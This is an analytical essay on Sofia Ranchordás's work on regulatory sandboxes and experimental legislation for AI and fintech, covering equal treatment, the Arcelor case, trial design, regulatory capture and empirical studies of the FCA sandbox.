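# Sofia Ranchordás on regulatory sandboxes and experimental regulation for AI

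## What regulatory sandboxes are and what Ranchordás expects of them

In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets selected firms test a new product under supervision for a limited time, with relaxed rules, softer enforcement or tailored advice. The idea began in British financial regulation in the mid-2010s. Regulators of energy, health care and personal data adopted it, and the European Union later included it in the AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence.

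Sofia Ranchordás, a professor of administrative law at Tilburg who also holds a chair at Luiss in Rome, treats regulatory sandboxes as a recent form of the much older practice of making laws on a trial basis. She wrote her 2021 articles on sandboxes while at Groningen. Before the first sandbox opened, she had published *The whys and woes of experimental legislation* (2013) and a comparative book on laws with expiry dates, *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014).

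### Laws made on trial

An experimental regulation is a temporary rule, limited to one area or group, that a lawmaker adopts to test a legal solution and evaluates at the end. France had such rules in the seventeenth century. As Ranchordás points out in *Experimental Regulations and Regulatory Sandboxes – Law Without Order?* (2021), their purpose then was to adapt national policy to local needs and budgets, and the idea of using them to collect evidence came much later. By 2018 more than fifty Dutch statutes allowed regulators to adopt experimental rules.

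In *Innovation Experimentalism in the Age of the Sharing Economy* (2015), which deals with platforms such as Uber and Airbnb, Ranchordás asks that an experimental regulation have an end date, bind only one group so that lawmakers can compare it with another, and have its results evaluated before lawmakers extend it to everybody. The end date is hard to get right. Her example is an American tax credit for renewable energy that came up for renewal every three years, while a wind farm takes three to seven years to develop. Investors could not tell whether the credit would outlast their project, and long-term investment slowed.

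Lawmakers can run such a trial by derogation or by devolution. A derogation legally exempts certain people or places from a rule for a time. In Ranchordás's example, the government lets drivers exceed the speed limit by 20 km/h at weekends on some motorways, then compares traffic flow and air quality with roads where the ordinary limit still applies. Under devolution, a central government lets lower levels of government try their own rules within a common framework, as France does with its local authorities under Article 72 of its constitution. Derogation gives a cleaner comparison because it tests one new rule against one old one. Devolution produces more ideas, but it is harder to tell which rule caused which effect when every town has a different rule.

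In 2015, for example, Portland, Oregon, let Uber and Lyft operate under a pilot scheme with conditions such as access for disabled riders. The city planned the pilot for four months, extended it in August, and had recommendations for permanent rules after six months. But Ranchordás mentions no comparison group in her account, and without one it is hard to know how much the city learned about its rules rather than about Uber.

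### From British finance to AI

In computer science, a sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without damaging the rest of the system. The term entered British policy on financial technology ("fintech") in August 2014, when the government wanted to make Britain the world capital of fintech. According to Ranchordás, the Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises British financial firms, ran the first set of regulatory sandboxes between 2015 and 2020.

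Most sandboxes follow a similar procedure. The regulator invites firms to apply. In finance, applicants have had to show that their product is genuinely innovative and would benefit customers, that they need the sandbox to test it, and that they have the resources to start. The regulator then selects a cohort, sets the terms of the trial, monitors it, and can expel firms that break the terms. British trials lasted six to twelve months, and French trials lasted up to two years.

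What the chosen firms receive goes by the name of regulatory relief, and it varies a good deal. In *Experimental Regulations for AI: Sandboxes for Morals and Mores* (2021), Ranchordás lists four forms:

- Tailored guidance: the regulator explains to the firm how the existing rules apply to its product. The rules stay as they are.
- Temporary derogation: the authority switches off specific rules for the length of the trial.
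- Regulatory comfort: the rules still bind the firm, but the regulator tells it in advance what it will regard as compliant and how it will approach enforcement, on agreed issues and for a set period.
- Confirmation: the regulator states which activities it considers permissible within a given framework.

Only derogation changes the law that applies to the firm. A firm with regulatory comfort knows what one authority intends to do, which is very useful, but presumably a customer or a competitor could still hold the firm to the rule.

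The national schemes that Ranchordás surveyed in 2021 are mostly at the mild end of this list. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a trial version of its sandbox in 2019 for organisations that use personal data in products with a demonstrable public benefit. When she wrote, the sandbox had six companies, whose projects included an AI service to support the clinical assessment of acute mental illness, and content moderation suited to children's ages. The first British pilot ended in September 2020 and prompted the Norwegian and French data protection authorities to set up their own sandboxes.

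Norway's regulator offered an almost pure form of regulatory comfort. It promised to take no enforcement measures against participants while they were developing their service, but it did not exempt them from the Personal Data Act. It accepted only a few of its applicants. The French authority, the CNIL, which devoted its first round to health care, offered less. Participants had to comply fully with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and the CNIL helped them build privacy into their products from the start. The CNIL could hardly have gone further because, as Ranchordás notes, a national authority cannot exempt anyone from EU law unless that law allows it.

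In her German example, public authorities and a private partner tested an autonomous delivery robot in Hamburg for seven months. She takes from the evaluation the lesson that organisers need a good estimate of how much time and money both sides will spend on monitoring. She thought it too early to draw conclusions about the results of any of these schemes.

Italy has gone further and built sandboxes that allow derogations from existing rules. Ranchordás and Valeria Vinci describe two in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Innovation-Friendly Regulation* (2024). In the fintech sandbox, supervisors can set aside certain provisions of their own regulations for up to eighteen months. Because the supervisors wrote these provisions, they are far easier to suspend than an EU regulation. The other sandbox, Sperimentazione Italia, is open to many sectors and waives existing rules for up to a year, with one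 possible extension. When Ranchordás and Vinci wrote, it had admitted two projects: self-driving buses in Turin and delivery robots in Milan.

### Why AI strains ordinary regulation

Lawmakers designed legal systems with human failings in mind. Ranchordás gives the examples of a tired tax officer who miscalculates a return and a welfare caseworker who lets a struggling mother's mistake pass although it could count as fraud. AI systems make some of the same mistakes and some different ones, and she gives three reasons why these legal systems deal poorly with AI.

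An AI system can manipulate consumers or spread discrimination across millions of people at once, far more than a single biased official could reach. AI systems can also be opaque. Courts and citizens expect to know the reasons for a decision, and those reasons are hard to give when a system is complex and changes quickly. The GDPR tries to address this through its rules on automated decisions, but member states have implemented those rules differently. Algorithmic decisions also blur the line EU law draws between direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of a protected trait, and indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage.

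Ranchordás and Vinci also raise a problem of timing, which they take from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early on, regulators can still shape a technology but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. An early supervised trial looks like a way out because it lets regulators learn some of this sooner.

Ranchordás observes that complaints about direct discrimination may come in at once, while subtler, indirect discrimination takes a long time to show. A trial of six or twelve months could easily miss it. And if scale is what makes AI harmful, a test on a small group is a poor way to find the harm. She does not draw this last conclusion, but it seems to follow from her diagnosis.

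### Who is supposed to benefit

Firms are expected to benefit because they can try a product on a real market with an expert regulator at hand, at lower cost and with less fear of accidentally breaking a rule. Regulators can observe the technology closely, which matters because firms know far more about their products than regulators do and are often reluctant to share what they know. If the regulator has suspended a rule, it can also learn whether the rule was needed to protect consumers. The public may get useful products that would otherwise never have reached the market, and the small size of the trial limits the damage if something goes wrong.

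In *Regulatory Sandboxes: One Decade On*, Hilary Allen (2025) reviews the record since the British launch and finds little empirical research. The research that exists suggests that sandboxes help the firms that take part, but it doesn't show how they affect regulation more broadly.

This gap is especially awkward for Ranchordás because she cares most about the benefit to regulation. In the conclusion of her AI article, she argues that the most important reason to use sandboxes and other legal experiments is that they contribute to evidence-based lawmaking and to the continuous reassessment of regulation. Politicians usually promote sandboxes as a remedy for rules that hold back innovation, which she calls a distraction. She writes that "AI regulatory sandboxes are not the answer to more innovation in artificial intelligence."

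Ranchordás was already arguing in her 2015 article against the myth of the lone genius in a garage who needs only to be left alone. She lists things the state paid for or helped develop, including the internet, the Google algorithm and NASA's inventions. The state also enforces the contracts and patents inventors rely on, and it supports research that no company would find profitable, such as drugs for rare diseases. She thinks the useful question is when and how the state should step in.

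She concedes a fair amount to the other side, though. Nineteenth-century lawmakers banned bicycles from roads and pavements because they fitted no existing category. Dutch authorities, insurers and the manufacturer argued for almost six years over the Segway, a two-wheeled electric scooter, for much the same reason. She also thought taxi rules were a poor fit for Uber and that regulators who applied them risked stifling something new. Helping innovation was a large part of why she recommended experimental rules in 2015, but by 2021 she gave it much lower priority.

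Ranchordás and Vinci give two more reasons for doubt. Research on legal systems and growth suggests that rigid rules may be better than flexible ones early in a technology's development, when investors need certainty before they commit. There is also no agreement on what advancing innovation means, especially once "responsible" innovation has to include values such as privacy and sustainability. A regulator that cannot define success will have trouble showing that its sandbox achieved it.

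A legal experiment will never match a laboratory one, and Ranchordás calls it a second-best alternative. She considers it useful only if it has a clear basis in legislation and evaluators apply objective criteria fixed beforehand.

### A definition that moves

All this assumes that a sandbox is an experiment, and Ranchordás has shifted her position on that. In the AI article she defines sandboxes as legal experiments that temporarily waive or modify national rules to promote innovation. This definition fits her own cases poorly, since she reports no waiver of data protection law in the British, Norwegian or French scheme. Her list of forms of relief also begins with guidance, which neither waives nor modifies any rule.

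In "Law Without Order?", from the same year, she still classes sandboxes as "experimental legal regimes", her umbrella term that also covers experimental laws and experimental regulations. But she now distinguishes sandboxes sharply from the other two. An experimental regulation changes the law for a representative part of the population, under a statute written for that purpose. Sandboxes, she writes, are "primarily enforcement policies" that treat a limited number of firms differently. In October 2021, in *Experimental lawmaking in the EU*, she widened the definition of a sandbox to include schemes that offer only bespoke guidance.

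By 2024 Ranchordás's emphasis had changed again. She and Vinci write that sandboxes "may thus not be experimental in the traditional sense", which they take to mean testing a new measure under wholly separate conditions. In their account, the key feature is now close collaboration between regulators and innovators. Ranchordás had described Norway's scheme in 2021 by its promise not to enforce, but she and Vinci use it as an example of a sandbox that offers only help with compliance. *Regulatory Sandboxes for Sustainable Finance* (2024), which she wrote with Roberta Meoli, still includes supervised experimentation alongside guidance and collaboration.

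The later definition is more accurate, at least for the schemes that data protection authorities run, but it makes her favourite argument harder to defend. A regulator can learn something about a licensing rule by suspending it for ten firms, provided there are similar firms to compare them with. If it instead spends six months advising ten firms on how to comply, it will learn where the rule is unclear and what compliance costs, which is useful to lawmakers. However, it will not learn what would have happened without the rule, because the rule applied all along.

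## Equal treatment, and why it depends on a sound experiment

A regulator that learns little from a sandbox may also have a legal problem, because it has favoured some firms over others for little benefit. This is the central argument of "Law Without Order?", in which Ranchordás holds that the principles of good science overlap with those of good lawmaking, so a careless experiment can break the law.

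Ranchordás reasons that any legal experiment treats people differently, because some live under the trial rule and others do not. An authority may do this only if the experiment requires the difference and the expected benefits outweigh the harm to those who lose out. The benefit of an experiment is mostly the evidence it produces. A badly designed one will probably produce no useful evidence, so the harm outweighs the benefit and the difference in treatment becomes disproportionate.

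On this reasoning, the word "expected" means that a trial is lawful or unlawful from the first day, depending on how well it is designed and not on whether the measure later works.

### The legal tests

An authority needs a legal basis before it can set rules aside. Ranchordás normally wants an explicit clause in a statute. In her AI article, she says the clause should set out the conditions of the experiment, which provisions the authority may suspend, who may suspend them and for how long. She makes an exception for a regulator whose powers already let it apply a law in different ways. Many sandboxes rest on general powers of this kind, and she thinks that leaves their legality open to question.

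Legal certainty means that people can know which rules bind them and the authorities. It has a static side, which requires laws to have definite content, and a dynamic side, which lets laws adapt as circumstances change. The Dutch Council of State, which advises the government on legislation, has often worried that experiments violate legal certainty. Ranchordás replies that an obsolete law can violate it too. She thinks an experiment is compatible with legal certainty if people can find out which regulator is running it, how long it will last, how it will end and what their legal position is in the meantime.

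The principle of equal treatment requires authorities to treat comparable cases alike unless they can objectively justify a difference. Ranchordás regards unequal treatment in an experiment as fully justified if the experiment has clear objectives, a representative sample and a fixed, reasonable period, and if it differentiates no more than strictly necessary. A representative sample would be hard to achieve in most sandboxes.

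### The Arcelor case

Ranchordás's main authority on equal treatment is a dispute over the emissions trading scheme the EU created in 2003. The scheme required steelworks, but not chemical plants or aluminium smelters, to hold a permit and surrender allowances covering all their greenhouse gas emissions. Arcelor and other steel companies objected because they competed with makers of plastics and aluminium, who emitted the same gases. The Council of State, France's highest administrative court, referred the case to the European Court of Justice.

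In May 2008, Advocate General Miguel Poiares Maduro, whose role was to advise that court before the judges decided, discussed the scheme in terms of "legislative experimentation". In the passage Ranchordás quotes, he reasons that an experiment has to apply a new policy to only some of the people it could cover, so that lawmakers can test the consequences before extending the rules, if appropriate, to everyone else. He found this compatible with equal treatment as long as the trial is temporary and follows objective criteria.

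In December 2008, the European Court of Justice upheld the scheme in *Société Arcelor Atlantique et Lorraine and Others v Premier ministre*, but accepted much of the steelmakers' case. It agreed that the sectors were comparable, because all greenhouse gas emissions can add to the same climate problem. It also agreed that the steelmakers were at a disadvantage regardless of the economic effect, because they had legal duties that the other sectors did not.

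But the judges found the difference justified. A lawmaker who sets up something new and complex may start small and learn from experience. The chemical sector had about 34,000 installations, against some 10,000 in the whole scheme, and including it would have made the scheme harder to run. The non-ferrous metals sector, which includes aluminium, emitted 16.2 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 1990, against 174.8 million for steel. The judges still required the lawmaker to choose sectors by objective criteria, using the scientific information available at the time, to show the court that those criteria existed, and to review the choice at reasonable intervals.

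This judgment supports Ranchordás's argument less than Maduro's opinion does. The judges wrote of a "step-by-step approach" and never called the scheme an experiment. They did not ask for a representative sample, and the scheme didn't have one, since it deliberately started with large emitters. They were also not very strict about borderline sectors. The steelmakers had pointed out that the scheme covered the paper industry, which emitted only 10.6 million tonnes, less than non-ferrous metals. The judges compared non-ferrous metals with steel but did not discuss paper. Evidently, a lawmaker can satisfy the court with a selection that would be useless for a controlled experiment.

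The French Constitutional Council came closer to her view in 1993. It accepted unequal treatment in an experiment if the legislature precisely defined the experiment's nature and scope and the cases in which authorities could undertake it. The legislature also had to specify how an evaluation would lead to keeping, changing, extending or abandoning the measure. Under these conditions, an experiment without a planned evaluation is unlawful, so legality depends partly on method. But the conditions don't require the evaluation to be done well, and Ranchordás's argument depends on that requirement.

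She admits that nobody has properly investigated what equal treatment means for sandboxes. The sharpest complaint she reports comes from the AMF, the French financial regulator, which objected that sandboxes divide a market into three classes: established firms under the full rules, new firms that the supervisor admits to the sandbox and in practice regulates lightly, and equally innovative firms that it does not admit. Firms in the third class must follow the full rules while competing with admitted firms that offer comparable services. They seem to have the best case in court, because the differences that may justify separate rules for an established bank and a start-up don't exist between two start-ups with nearly the same app.

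### What a trial can show

Internal validity is the degree to which a trial shows that the measure being tested, and nothing else, caused the result. External validity is the degree to which the result holds beyond the people, firms or places in the trial.

Suppose that in Ranchordás's weekend speed-limit trial the air beside the faster motorways gets dirtier. If the ministry only compares this winter with last summer, it cannot tell whether speed or the weather caused the change, so the trial has poor internal validity. The ministry can fix most of this problem by also measuring similar motorways under the old limit on the same weekends. Ranchordás insists on simultaneous comparison because many legal experiments apply the new rule to the whole population and then compare the result with the past.

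Suppose the ministry chose only quiet rural motorways. The finding may be right for those roads but worthless for a ring road around a city, so the trial lacks external validity. A city driver could also fairly ask why the ministry picked those roads. Ranchordás herself says that an authority that tries a rule on a small, specific group without explaining the choice breaches equal treatment, proportionality and transparency, and also cannot generalise from the result.

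In *Tracing the Evolutionary Path of Experimental Law*, Alexandre Flückiger (2024) describes a 1982 ruling by the Swiss Federal Supreme Court that the government could try out a temporary speed limit of 50 km/h in urban areas, even if only in some places. The court saw the trial as a step towards a well-founded permanent rule and found no breach of equal treatment.

### Experiments that taught little

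In 2019 the French Council of State, which advises the government, published a study of the national and local experiments of the previous two decades. It found that most had methodological flaws. Some had contradictory objectives. In others, the authorities had drawn the sample badly, broken off the trial or extended the measure to everyone before evaluating it. The Council also found that experiments meant to reduce burdens had increased them overall, because each brought its own compliance rules.

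Its most damaging finding was that authorities had used some experiments to support decisions they had already taken. If no result could change the decision, the evidence has no value to the lawmaker. By Ranchordás's argument, such a trial is unlawful even if it is statistically sound. According to Flückiger, a Swiss government rule forbids anyone to present a measure as experimental when they know from the outset that it is permanent.

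Ranchordás adds two Dutch cases. In 2012 an experimental law let dentists set their own prices, which the state had regulated until then. The law covered the whole country, so there was no control group. Political pressure ended the trial early. The health care regulator's preliminary evaluation was too limited to show whether the trial would have succeeded, and politicians disregarded it. The dentists' association went to court without success, then complained to the national ombudsman about the lack of transparency and the poor implementation.

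The trial was hopeless as an experiment, but it is an odd illustration of Ranchordás's argument about equality. The law covered the whole country, so it treated all dentists alike. If they had a legal grievance, it was presumably about legal certainty, because they could not rely on the trial running its course.

Her other case, on Dutch doctoral candidates, fits much better. These candidates are normally university employees, but an experimental decree allowed universities to treat them as students with scholarships. The hope was to create more places, lower costs and give candidates more freedom to design their own projects. According to Ranchordás, only the University of Groningen, where she then worked, was interested. With a single university and hardly any controls, no one could tell whether the scholarships or something else about Groningen explained the results. The scholarship students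 were doing doctoral research on worse terms than colleagues with contracts, and felt unequally treated. The experiment was due to run until August 2024.

Ranchordás cites no judgment that struck down either experiment, and the dentists lost. The cases show that governments run bad trials and that people resent them, but not that courts treat bad methods as a breach of the law.

### Four out of twenty-five

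The Norwegian data protection authority's AI sandbox is a practical example of the problem. Ranchordás reports that it received twenty-five applications from public and private organisations and selected four projects, which started in March 2021. These figures are a good test of her argument, though she doesn't analyse them.

If all four projects end in useful services that comply with the law, the sandbox may have helped, but an authority that was any good at choosing would have picked projects that were likely to do well anyway. Suppose ten of the twenty-five would have succeeded without help. An authority that can recognise those ten can pick four of them and get a perfect record even if its advice is worthless. If it had drawn the four by lot, the chance of getting only projects from those ten would have been under 2%, so a perfect record would have been evidence that the sandbox helped.

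The twenty-one unsuccessful applicants are a poor comparison group for the same reason. The authority chose the other four, and the qualities that led it to choose them may also explain why they did better.

A lottery among all applicants would be wasteful, since some proposals will be bad. The authority could instead reject the unsuitable ones, draw lots among the rest, and follow both the winners and the losers. That would also be fairer to the losers, because nobody would have rejected them out of personal preference. Ranchordás is right here that improving the science also improves the law.

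But four projects are too few for random assignment to work well, because chance differences between groups tend to even out only as the groups grow. In the example above, a random draw would give at least three successes out of four about 16% of the time even if the sandbox had no effect. Norway would have needed several cohorts before the results could show much about the sandbox's effect.

### Her safeguards

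Ranchordás wants regulators to state in advance, in plain terms, what effect they expect a measure to have. For example, a sandbox might test whether relief from licensing requirements helps firms innovate. The regulator should set out the forms of relief it could use and recommend one. Evidence should also show that the experiment is objectively needed and not just a response to lobbying.

The experiment's duration should be fixed but proportionate, depending on the sector, the experiment's complexity, its effect on people's rights and how long participants are willing to stay. Ranchordás also asks for comparable groups that represent the population or sector, with random assignment where possible. She wants the regulator to decide beforehand on the evaluation's criteria, timing, evaluator and data, and on the circumstances that would justify stopping or extending the trial. She takes some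 of this from the French Council of State, which recommends planning data collection before launch and, ideally, gathering similar data on a comparable group outside the experiment.

A general framework of this kind would give judges a basis for asking whether a regulator left a firm out for reasons inherent in the experiment or simply because it preferred another firm. It would also let other regulators repeat a trial with a new cohort, which is probably the most realistic remedy for very small samples.

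Ranchordás recommends that participation be voluntary as far as possible and that participants be representative, but these two aims are in tension. Voluntary participation makes a trial easier to defend in law, and the Swiss government also gives it priority. However, firms that volunteer for close supervision by a regulator are unlikely to be typical of their sector. They may be more careful than other firms, or more worried about their product.

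### Whether the justification reaches sandboxes

Maduro's reasoning applies best to a trial that could lead to a rule for everyone. A sandbox that waives a licensing requirement can be such a trial, since lawmakers might later abolish the requirement. But regulators choose promising firms, and a waiver that works for them may be dangerous if extended to others.

The reasoning applies much less well to a sandbox that offers only advice, because such a sandbox doesn't test a rule that the legislature could extend. In *Legal enclaves as a test environment for innovative products* (2021), Philipsen, Stamhuis and de Jong distinguish trials of a rule, which often compare an experimental group with a control group, from trials of a product, which show how it behaves in real conditions. They place sandboxes among the trials of products and, like Ranchordás, class them as enforcement policy. Choosing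 promising products makes sense in a product trial, but Maduro was defending trials of policy, so a regulator that isn't testing a policy can't rely on his defence.

Ranchordás partly addresses this problem in her AI article, where she asks that the individuals who try out an AI system in a sandbox form a representative sample. This is feasible even with only one firm, and it would help the regulator learn more about the product, such as whether it works worse for some groups of users. However, it would not help a competitor that was rejected from the sandbox.

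The judges' own reasoning in Arcelor may support an advisory sandbox better than Maduro's. They accepted administrative difficulty as a reason to start small, and a regulator with only enough staff to advise four firms could give a similar reason. But the judges were reviewing a legislature, to which they allowed broad discretion over political and economic choices, and a regulator may get less. They also had hard figures, such as tonnes of carbon dioxide. "Genuinely innovative" is a much more subjective criterion, and a rejected firm could reasonably ask for proof that the regulator applied it evenly.

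Unequal treatment is easier to justify when a sandbox gives only advice, because the same rules still bind participants and outside firms. The outsiders miss expert help and perhaps an edge with investors. That disadvantage is real, but smaller than having to buy a licence that a rival doesn't need. A regulator could reduce it further by publishing its advice.

Regulators can also avoid most of the selection problem with a class waiver. Philipsen and colleagues describe the Australian financial regulator's version, under which any firm that meets certain requirements and reports to the regulator may test for twelve months unless the regulator objects. Most firms of the kind the AMF worried about would be able to take part. The regulator would also have more firms to learn from, but would know less about each of them.

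Ranchordás generally responds to demands for rigour by arguing that legal experiments neither need nor aim to match laboratory science or clinical trials. Her model is the field experiment, in which researchers test a social policy in ordinary life and accept some loss of control. Such experiments have produced meaningful results in development economics, so she has good reason to think lawmakers can do better than they do now.

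This is a fair answer to anyone who would reject every imperfect trial, but it is less helpful to a judge, who has to decide how imperfect a trial can be before it becomes unlawful. Ranchordás lists safeguards but does not say which are indispensable. Proportionality suggests a sliding scale, on which a missing control group might be excusable in six months of free advice but not in a two-year waiver of consumer protection rules. Most advisory sandboxes would then probably survive a legal challenge, even if lawmakers learned very little from them.

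## Cooperation between regulators and firms, and the risk of capture

A sandbox that offers only advice depends on contact between officials and firms. Ranchordás and Vinci focus on this contact in their 2024 article, and they worry that it can lead to regulatory capture, in which firms influence a regulator so that regulation serves them at the public's expense.

### How cooperation can become capture

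In a sandbox, the regulator learns about the firm's product, and the firm gets guidance or a waiver in return. But the firm can also use each meeting to argue that some rule is pointless. Officials who spend months with one firm will hear that argument far more often than they hear from its competitors or customers.

Secrecy increases the risk of capture. If the terms of a sandbox trial are secret, a competitor that sees a firm operating without a licence cannot tell whether the experiment required the waiver or the firm persuaded the regulator to do it a favour. Nobody can hold the regulator to account either.

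Ranchordás and Vinci think regulators can cooperate with firms without being captured. They think regulation should come from conversation and compromise with the people it binds, as most of it does. They borrow a distinction from the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss between strong capture, which defeats a regulation's public purpose, and weak capture, which can be a compromise that still serves the public. But they also say that a regulation is captured only if it no longer serves the public interest. By that definition, most weak capture would not be capture, so the distinction does little to help an outsider judge a particular waiver.

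Ranchordás and Vinci admit that it is also hard to imagine a few start-ups capturing a regulator in six months. Established firms have had decades to do it. Ranchordás and Vinci cite research on the legal profession, where special interests helped to create rules that kept out new services such as online divorce platforms. In a field like that, a sandbox might weaken incumbents' hold.

### Sperimentazione Italia

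Their main case is Sperimentazione Italia, the general-purpose sandbox that Italy created by decree in 2020. Start-ups, established companies, universities and research centres can apply to the department for digitalisation in the prime minister's office. Applicants describe the innovation, its benefits and risks, and how they would limit the risks. They must also list the rules that block the project, because the scheme is only for projects that existing law does not allow.

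The department has 30 days to assess the request and another 30 to authorise or reject it, a timetable that Ranchordás and Vinci call optimistic. The trial can last a year and be extended once. When it ends, the participant submits a report, and the ministries assess the results and may propose permanently changing the suspended rule. The decree excludes financial activities that need authorisation, national security, preventive public-security measures, elections and referendums, and civil records such as births, marital status and electronic identity cards.

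Ranchordás and Vinci object that requiring firms to identify the rule that obstructs them may discourage applications. The requirement probably also affects what the government learns, because the firm has every reason to document how the rule burdens it, while nobody has a matching duty to document what the rule protects. The application must also cover risks, but the firm writes that part too.

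When Ranchordás and Vinci wrote, the scheme had admitted only the Turin buses, in an area of around five kilometres, and the Milan delivery robots. They conclude that it has yet to attract much market interest. However, a case study by the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation reports many requests, mostly about mobility. If that is right, the problem may have been admission, and it would be useful to know why the other projects did not get in.

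The government announced both trials in press releases but did not publish the authorisations. This is the most serious defect in the scheme, because the authorisation sets the terms of each trial. Without seeing it, a rival robot maker cannot find out which traffic rules the government suspended, and pedestrians in Milan cannot check what safeguards protect them.

### Specialist regulators and vague admission tests

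Ranchordás and Vinci have more confidence in sector-specific sandboxes. These have narrower aims and clearer criteria, and the regulator that runs them already knows the firms and the rules. An office that accepts projects from any sector, from buses to robots, has to rely on expertise from elsewhere. Italy's digital transformation department described the authorisation of the Milan robots as joint work with the economic development and infrastructure ministries in its press release, *Innovazione* (2022).

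Italy's fintech sandbox is also more open. The committee responsible for it, the Comitato FinTech (2026), has published a report on its activities in 2023 and 2024 that covers the monitoring of first-round projects. The decree that governs the sandbox provides for this report.

Applications to Italy's fintech sandbox have fallen despite its openness and detailed criteria. According to a consultation paper on its reform, *Documento per la consultazione pubblica* (2025), the first round drew 52 applications and admitted 16 projects, while the second drew 10 and admitted 3. The supervisors attributed the drop partly to waning interest, which Britain and Spain had also seen, and partly to a complicated procedure and heavy paperwork.

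A specialist regulator is harder to fool, but it has more reasons to stay on good terms with the firms. A financial supervisor deals with the same industry year after year, and its staff may hope to work there one day. The office behind Sperimentazione Italia, by contrast, may never deal with the Turin bus operator again. Ranchordás and Vinci accept that capture can happen in both kinds of sandbox, but they have little evidence for comparing the two.

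Their criticism of the admission test is stronger. Sperimentazione Italia requires "a positive impact on the quality of the environment or life" and the potential to succeed. The test is meant to select responsible innovation, but the values that term covers can conflict. A delivery robot that replaces a van might reduce pollution but also block a wheelchair on a narrow pavement.

Almost any applicant can claim to improve life, so such a loose test leaves the decision to the official's judgement, which a firm with good access can influence. The fintech sandbox also requires responsible innovation, but there it means adding value for users and making the financial system more efficient. These criteria are still vague, but a financial supervisor has some idea how to assess them.

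### Who gains from a sandbox

The best evidence on participants comes from the sandbox of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). In *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox*, Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020) studied how much capital fintech firms raised between 2014 and mid-2019. The FCA had admitted 118 firms in five cohorts, so the researchers could compare firms already in the sandbox with firms that had passed the same selection but would enter later. After firms entered, the capital they raised increased by 14% to 15% over the next two years.

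They then compared participants with firms that never entered but were similar in age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive. The increase was almost the same, at 15%, or about $700,000. The probability of raising any capital rose by 50%. In the published version, *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), they also report better survival and more patents.

The effect was strongest in the first two quarters after entry and had largely faded after a year. Cornelli and colleagues infer that investors treat admission as a certificate of quality. They also think FCA guidance lowers regulatory costs, since firms gained less if their chief executive had a background in financial law.

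In *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) studied the same five cohorts and found no such gain. They matched 38 sandbox firms with 38 other high-growth start-ups from the same industries and founding years. Sandbox firms raised money in 17.4% of quarters and the others in 12.8%. But the sandbox firms' rate was 19.6% before they entered the sandbox and 16.2% afterwards. After adjusting for industry and date, they found no significant change. They conclude that the FCA was better at selecting strong firms than at improving them.

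Hellmann and colleagues suggest that the two studies' results differ partly because they use different statistical models. From a small sample, Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising money in a given quarter by 1.4 percentage points, with a margin of error of about seven points either way, so entry may have modestly raised it. Cornelli and colleagues found a more positive result, but their 15% estimate is not settled.

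Hellmann and colleagues also found benefits for firms outside the sandbox. Two or three quarters after a firm entered, more start-ups appeared in its industry, and after four quarters more of them raised money. This is some evidence against the fear that a sandbox simply takes business from outsiders. But the outsiders in the study are all high-growth firms in the industry, not the applicants the FCA rejected. A regulator that favoured industries that were already growing could also produce the same pattern.

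They suggest that such spillovers occur partly because firms can copy regulatory solutions. The first regulated equity crowdfunding platform in Britain agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves after short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect similar treatment. This may be good for competition, but anyone who thinks a quiz is poor protection for amateur investors will see it as letting the industry write its own rules.

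### What the regulator learns

These studies offer little support for Ranchordás's argument about learning, because they measure funding, growth, survival and patents, not whether regulators went on to write better rules. Firms would also raise money, perhaps more of it, in a sandbox where they had captured the regulator. Cornelli and colleagues say it was too early to study the effects on consumers or financial stability.

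In her 2025 review, Allen is more pessimistic than Ranchordás about what regulators learn from sandboxes. Firms that already comply with the law don't need to apply, and firms that think the law doesn't cover them won't bother. Regulators therefore see only the firms they have chosen, most of which want relief from rules.

She also describes "cognitive capture", in which officials who get most of their information from an industry come to adopt its views, even without being bribed. The risk grows when the technology is hard to understand and the officials lack the expertise to question what they hear. A regulator that has chosen a firm for a sandbox also has a stake in the firm's success and can start promoting it. The regulator may then be slow to share bad news with other regulators, although sharing lessons was supposed to be one of the sandbox's benefits.

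Her most telling example is Douglas Sarro's study of the sandboxes that Canadian provincial securities regulators ran for crypto trading platforms. When the trials ended, the platforms still could not comply with the ordinary rules. The regulators let the special terms continue because enforcing those rules would in effect have closed the businesses. Sarro also found that the regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled a familiar one or had already harmed enough consumers to attract public attention.

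Allen doubts that regulators need sandboxes to learn about technology. She cites a 2019 report by a UN financial inclusion office and a Cambridge research centre, which found that regulators can answer most of the questions that sandbox tests raise without a live trial. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had badly underestimated the cost of running a sandbox. An ordinary advice office is cheaper and open to more firms.

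Allen argues against AI sandboxes partly because she thought generative AI had few good uses, and her evidence includes a model that miscounted the letters in "strawberry". That part of her case has dated quickly. Her argument about capture doesn't depend on it, and if anything becomes more serious as the technology gets harder for officials to understand. The capture argument applies best to sandboxes that waive rules, since an advisory scheme has no waiver to make permanent.

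Ranchordás could reply that an advice office cannot test what happens when a rule is suspended, but few sandboxes test this with a comparison group. The others seem unlikely to do better than Allen's cheaper alternative.

### A more hopeful article on sustainable finance

In their article on sustainable finance, Ranchordás and Meoli are more optimistic. They argue that sandboxes could help investment firms test green products and could expose false environmental claims before the products reach the market, because a regulator would check the claims against the data. They cite the 15% funding increase as evidence that participants benefit. They omit the contrary result of Hellmann and colleagues, although Ranchordás and Vinci had listed that study in a footnote.

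The risk of capture takes up far less space. Near the end, Ranchordás and Meoli concede that officials may be captured, that evidence from a cohort may be biased, and that a small trial cannot reveal systemic problems. They rely on constructive dialogue and careful method to deal with these problems. They also welcome the regulator's shift from supervisor to "facilitator", which is close to what Allen fears.

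Their examples don't yet justify the optimism. Tred, a British participant in the FCA's green fintech scheme, used it to start building a bank around a debit card, with trees planted as customers spent money. Tred has since closed. The Greek competition authority's sandbox is more promising because it is designed to screen out proposals that merely mention sustainability, but the authors report no results from it.

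The findings on funding also suggest a danger specific to green finance. If investors treat admission to a sandbox as a certificate, a regulator that admits a product with weak environmental claims makes those claims more credible, and a sandbox meant to prevent greenwashing could contribute to it.

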